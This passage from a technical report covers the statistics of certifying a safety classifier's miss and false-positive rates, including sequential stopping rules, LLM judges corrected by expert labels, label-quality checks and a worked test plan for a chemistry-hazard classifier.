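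Random sampling has the same weakness. *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks* (2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly matches one in a million of 10 billion unrelated pairs. A random sample of a million pairs has a 37% chance of containing no errors, in which case the researcher would estimate zero errors instead of 10,000.

Stratification can loosen a certified bound. If the experts find no misses among the 1,000 items sampled from the low-scoring stratum, and the developer assigns half of the 5% risk to that stratum, it could still contain about 355 misses, which alone would allow a miss rate of 27%. A random sample of 2,000 items from the whole pool with no misses would give a bound of 13%, because nearly all of its labels would come from the large stratum. Score-based strata therefore help to find misses and estimate their number,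 but are poorly suited to certifying that few remain.

### Stopping a test early

The simplest sequential rule is to stop testing once the classifier has failed, which doesn't change the result. In the 970-item test that allows 12 misses, the developer can stop at the thirteenth miss. A classifier with a true miss rate of 5% would reach that point after about 260 items.

Stopping early to declare a pass requires more care, because each look at the results is another chance to pass by luck. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) converts any fixed-size test into one that can stop at any time. After each item, the tester calculates the probability that the full test would end in a pass if the classifier's error rate on the remaining items were exactly at the limit. Once this probability exceeds a threshold set in advance, the tester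 can stop and declare a pass.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses another approach, "testing by betting". The tester starts with a stake of one unit of imaginary money and bets that the miss rate is below the limit. For a limit of 2%, one possible bet multiplies the stake by 0.995/0.98 each time the classifier catches an item and divides it by four each time it misses one. If the true miss rate is 2%, the stake stays the same on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore claim a miss rate below 2% as soon as the stake reaches 20.

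| Misses found | Items needed in a fixed-size test | Items needed with this bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 198 |
| 1 | 236 | 290 |
| 2 | 313 | 382 |

In a fixed-size test, the developer has to choose a row beforehand. With the bet, the developer can start at the top row and continue after each miss, but needs 22% to 33% more items.

The developer can change the size of the bet during the test without raising the 5% risk, as long as they set each bet before seeing the next result. The best size depends on the true miss rate. With the bet fixed at the size suited to a true rate of 1%, a classifier that misses nothing passes after 296 items. A classifier with a true rate of 1% would pass after about 960 items on average, which saves almost nothing over the 970-item test but removes the 18% chance of failing. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same bet needs only about 317 items. Sequential testing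 saves most when the classifier is much better or much worse than the developer expected.

A badly chosen formula can cost far more than it saves. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) stops once the measured violation rate plus a margin falls below the limit. After n items, the margin is

√( ln(2 · log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the permitted risk, here 0.05. With no misses at all, this margin takes about 7,900 items to fall below 2%. The formula is valid at every stopping time, but it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for rare events.

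The *Adaptive auditing* paper reports that its tests can sometimes support rigorous conclusions with as few as 20 observations. That may be enough to expose a bad system, but it is not enough to certify a low miss rate on randomly drawn items, because finding no misses in 20 items is still consistent with a miss rate of 14%.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies a stopping rule to a different quantity, the probability that the next input will produce a failure testers have not seen before. Testing ends once an upper bound on this probability drops below a chosen threshold. A developer could use the rule to decide when to stop searching for new kinds of miss. The total miss rate may be higher, because it also includes the kinds already seen.

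### Language-model labels corrected by experts

A language model can label thousands of items for very little money. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. Its raw labels give a biased error rate, but a small sample that experts have also labelled can correct the bias. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, or PPI:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the expert sample − experts' rate on the same sample).

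Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a collection of chemistry texts is hazardous. The true share is 30%, and the judge labels 90% of hazardous texts and 90% of benign texts correctly. It labels 34% of 10,000 texts as hazardous. On a separate random sample of 500, the judge also labels 34% as hazardous, while the experts label 30% as hazardous. The judge's rate is four percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate is 34% minus four points, or 30%.

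The variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give the typical error of each method in this example. The last column shows how many expert labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Standard error, percentage points | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 500 expert labels alone | 2.05 | 500 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.78 | 660 |
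| PPI | 1.48 | 960 |
| PPI with tuning (PPI++) | 1.34 | 1,160 |

The tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor chosen to minimise the variance, here 0.71. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of variation in the experts' labels that the judge's labels explain. In the example, R² is about 60%.

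The method needs a judge that has never seen the experts' labels for these items. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train and correct the judge makes its errors look too small and the intervals too narrow.

PPI also assumes that the expert sample resembles the large set. If the 500 texts came instead from a test set that was half hazardous, the judge's false positives and false negatives would cancel out, the correction would be zero, and the estimate would stay at 34%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prefer it for this reason in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. To reduce its variance, they have experts label a small pilot sample, about ten items of each class, and use the judge's errors on it to decide how many more of each class to label.

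Even the Rogan-Gladen formula fails if the judge's accuracy changes. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to judge two other models' answers to exam questions. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one model's calibration labels to correct the results for both can reverse a comparison, and in one of Fiedler's cases the corrected estimate put the worse model ahead with high confidence. A safety developer who corrects a judge on one version of a classifier should therefore check the judge again on the next version, because that version may make different kinds of misses.

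### Why a judge cannot certify rare errors

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same expert labels directly on test items. Their formula implies that a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of item must make errors about as rarely as the system it is checking. To give the more precise estimate, the judge needs an accuracy of about 98.1% when the system's error rate is 2%, and 99.5% when it is 0.5%.

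None of the seven judges tested on people's preferences between chatbots' answers met the condition, although stronger judges came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The corrected intervals for the preference data contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

PPI++ has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen method in this comparison, but the gain is still tiny for the misses in ordinary traffic. If a judge recognises 90% of the hazards in the chemistry classifier's unflagged pool and 99% of the benign items, it would mark about 1,000 items as hazardous, including 18 of the 20 misses. But its labels would explain only 1.6% of the variation in the experts' labels, so adding them to 500 expert labels would be about as good as having 508 expert labels. The developer would do better to have experts read the 1,000 marked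 items, since they would find 18 real misses. The experts would still need to label a random sample of the other 97,500 items to bound the number of misses the judge overlooked.

The usual intervals also become unreliable when errors are rare, for the same reason as the Wald interval. If the judge and the experts agree that all 500 sampled items are benign, the correction's measured variance is zero. The exact upper bound on the hazardous share is still 0.6%, based only on the 500 expert labels. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses model predictions to choose what people label, reports that its intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 expert-labelled items to report corrected results, but a much larger sample can still contain no errors.

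*Noisy but Valid* (2026) comes closest to what a developer needs. It tests whether a system's failure rate exceeds a limit, and makes the pass mark stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. This controls the risk of a false pass, but when the limit is tight, experts must check the judge on a great many items to keep the allowance small.

*BioDisclose*, the benchmark of answers to restricted biomedical requests, shows how good an automatic grader can be. Zhu and colleagues compared their grader with two annotators on 250 answers. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.932 before adjudication. The grader matched the adjudicated label, one of four levels, for 91.2% of the answers. For identifying answers with at least technical details, its recall was 0.911 and its precision was 0.854.

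If those rates are unweighted, the only counts that fit them are 4 misses among 45 such answers or 8 among 90, which put the upper bound on the grader's miss rate at 19% or 15% respectively. The researchers also chose the 250 answers partly by the grader's own predicted levels, so its recall across all 2,400 answers could differ. A grader of this quality can compare AI systems whose disclosure rates range from 9% to 64%, but it could not help certify a miss rate of 2%.

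### Improving the labels

All these designs treat the experts' verdicts as correct. The usual way to make the labels more accurate is to have two experts label each item independently and a third settle their disagreements. This doesn't correct mistakes that all three share, but it removes most independent ones. If each expert independently misses 5% of hazards and wrongly flags 2% of benign items, the final labels will be wrong for only 0.7% of hazardous items and 0.12% of benign ones.

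A developer can detect some of the mistakes that experts share by hiding items with known answers among the others and counting the experts' errors on them. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) describes a similar system, which estimates workers' accuracy from items that also have a trusted "auditor label". The method assumes that those items are a random sample of all items, so a developer who plants only textbook cases will overestimate the experts' accuracy. The known answers also need to come from outside the group that wrote the guideline, or they may contain the same mistakes.

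Pilot rounds expose faults in the guideline before they affect the test. In the traditional process, as Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) describe it in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, several annotators label the same small set of documents, the project team measures their agreement, and its leaders revise the guideline and repeat the exercise. Kim and colleagues imitated this with language models as annotators. In each round they looked for the most frequent type of error, wrote one general rule with an explicit exception, and checked that it would not change labels that were already right. They stopped when a revision brought no improvement, and discarded that revision.

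They revised the guideline on 10 documents and measured the results on 100 others. They report that the revisions helped but left much room for improvement. A safety developer should also keep pilot and test items separate, because agreement on the items that shaped a guideline will overstate agreement on new ones.

### More items or more labels per item

Labelling each item twice halves the number of items a budget can cover. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for machine translations, rating n documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice, so it recommends spending the budget on more items.

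That advice suits rankings, because random rating errors affect all the translation systems in much the same way and average out. In a test of rare misses, a benign item wrongly labelled hazardous usually gets counted as a miss, and these false misses accumulate as the test grows.

The next table shows the chance that the chemistry classifier passes a test of its 2% limit when its true miss rate is 1%. The developer has a budget of 2,000 judgements from the experts just described. The number of items that end up labelled hazardous determines how many misses are allowed.

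| Share of collected items that are truly hazardous | One label per item | Two labels, with adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | less than 0.1% | 38% |
| 95% | 92% | 70% |

If half the collected items are benign, single labels make the test almost impossible to pass, whatever its size. If 95% are hazardous, as they might be when chemists write them for the purpose, few benign items can be mislabelled, and the larger test is the better choice. The developer should first estimate how many benign items will be labelled hazardous. For a 2% claim, extra money should go to more items if these mislabelled items would add less than about 0.1 percentage points to the measured error rate, and to better labels if they would add 1 point or more.

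The developer cannot tell from single labels alone how often the experts are wrong, so even the first kind of test needs some double-labelled and planted items. The plan below double-labels everything. This costs more than the design recommended in the table for well-prepared questions, but the developer does not have to assume beforehand that the questions are well prepared.

### A full plan for the chemistry classifier

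The developer wants to certify a miss rate of at most 2% and a false-positive rate of at most 0.5%, each at 95% confidence. It expects the true rates to be half those limits. The threshold, the guideline and the pass marks are final before anyone sees a test label.

**Hazardous items.** The test needs the equivalent of about 970 independent items. One hundred chemists, none of whom helped build the classifier, each write 19 questions that they consider hazardous. If 95% of these are in fact hazardous, about 1,800 remain, or 18 per chemist. With an assumed correlation of 0.05 between questions by the same chemist, the design effect is 1 + 17 × 0.05, or 1.85, so the 1,800 questions are equivalent to about 973 independent ones. The classifier passes if it misses no more than 22 questions.

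The correlation is a guess until the developer has data from an earlier version. If it is 0.1, the questions count as only 667 independent ones, and the classifier can miss no more than about 18. The developer should write down beforehand how it will calculate the correlation and the final bound, preferably with a model of the groups instead of this shortcut.

**Benign items.** Only a flagged item can be a false positive, so experts don't have to label the rest to count false positives. The developer draws 8,000 conversations at random from ordinary traffic, each from a different user, and runs the classifier on them. At 1% prevalence it should flag about 100, of which about 20 will be benign. The classifier passes the test if no more than 28 are benign, which puts the upper bound on its false-positive rate just under 0.5%. Experts also label 100 unflagged conversations, mixed in with the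 flagged ones, so that they cannot guess which ones the classifier flagged.

**Label quality.** Two chemists label each question independently, without having written it or seen the classifier's output, and a third settles disagreements. The developer mixes in 150 benign and 150 hazardous questions that are about as difficult as the rest and whose correct labels come from an outside institution. If the chemists' final labels are all correct on these benign questions, label specificity is at least 98%. Benign questions mislabelled as hazardous then add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the measured miss rate. If the final labels are wrong on at most two of the added hazardous questions, label sensitivity is at least 95%. Experts as accurate as those in the earlier example would meet both conditions about three times in four.

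The sensitivity floor limits what the developer can claim. If the experts overlook 5% of hazards and the classifier misses all of those, the total miss rate could be as high as 6.9%, the same as when a test set omits 5% of real hazards. The developer therefore has to state that the 2% claim covers only hazards the experts recognise. The developer should also report separately how many questions were called hazardous by their writers but not by the other chemists, and how many of those the classifier passed.

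**Experts' time.** The estimate assumes 30 minutes to write a question, 5 minutes to label an item and 15 minutes to settle a disagreement.

| Task | Items | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Writing questions | 1,900 | 950 |
| Two pilot rounds, double-labelled | 200 | 33 |
| Labelling the questions twice | 1,900 | 317 |
| Labelling the traffic items twice | 200 | 33 |
| Labelling the planted items twice | 300 | 50 |
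| Settling disagreements | about 210 | 53 |
| Total | | about 1,440 |

Writing the questions takes about two-thirds of the time. Finding 970 hazardous items in ordinary traffic would take about 8,100 hours, even with only one label per item, but the result would apply to real traffic rather than to questions written for a test.

**Bounds within reach.** The next table shows what the same data could support at each of four limits.

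| Limit | Miss rate, for hazards the experts recognise | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes, easily | Yes, easily |
| 2% | Yes, with at most 22 misses in 1,800 | Yes, easily |
| 0.5% | Only with at most one miss | Yes, with at most 28 false flags in 8,000 |
| 0.1% | No | Only with at most three false flags |

A classifier whose true error rates are half the claimed limits would pass the miss-rate test about four times in five and the false-positive test about 96% of the time.

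The developer could tighten the false-positive limit to 0.1% by testing 20,000 conversations, and experts would have to label only about 210 flagged items. The classifier would pass with up to 12 false flags, but it would have to improve first, since its expected false-positive rate is 0.25%.

The developer could not certify a miss rate of 0.1% by collecting more questions from the same hundred chemists. If questions by the same chemist have a correlation of 0.05, then any number of questions from a hundred chemists is equivalent to at most 2,000 independent items, and certifying 0.1% takes 2,995 without a single miss. The developer would need at least 150 chemists, even if each wrote an unlimited number of questions. Showing that the labels were accurate enough would also take well over a thousand planted items.
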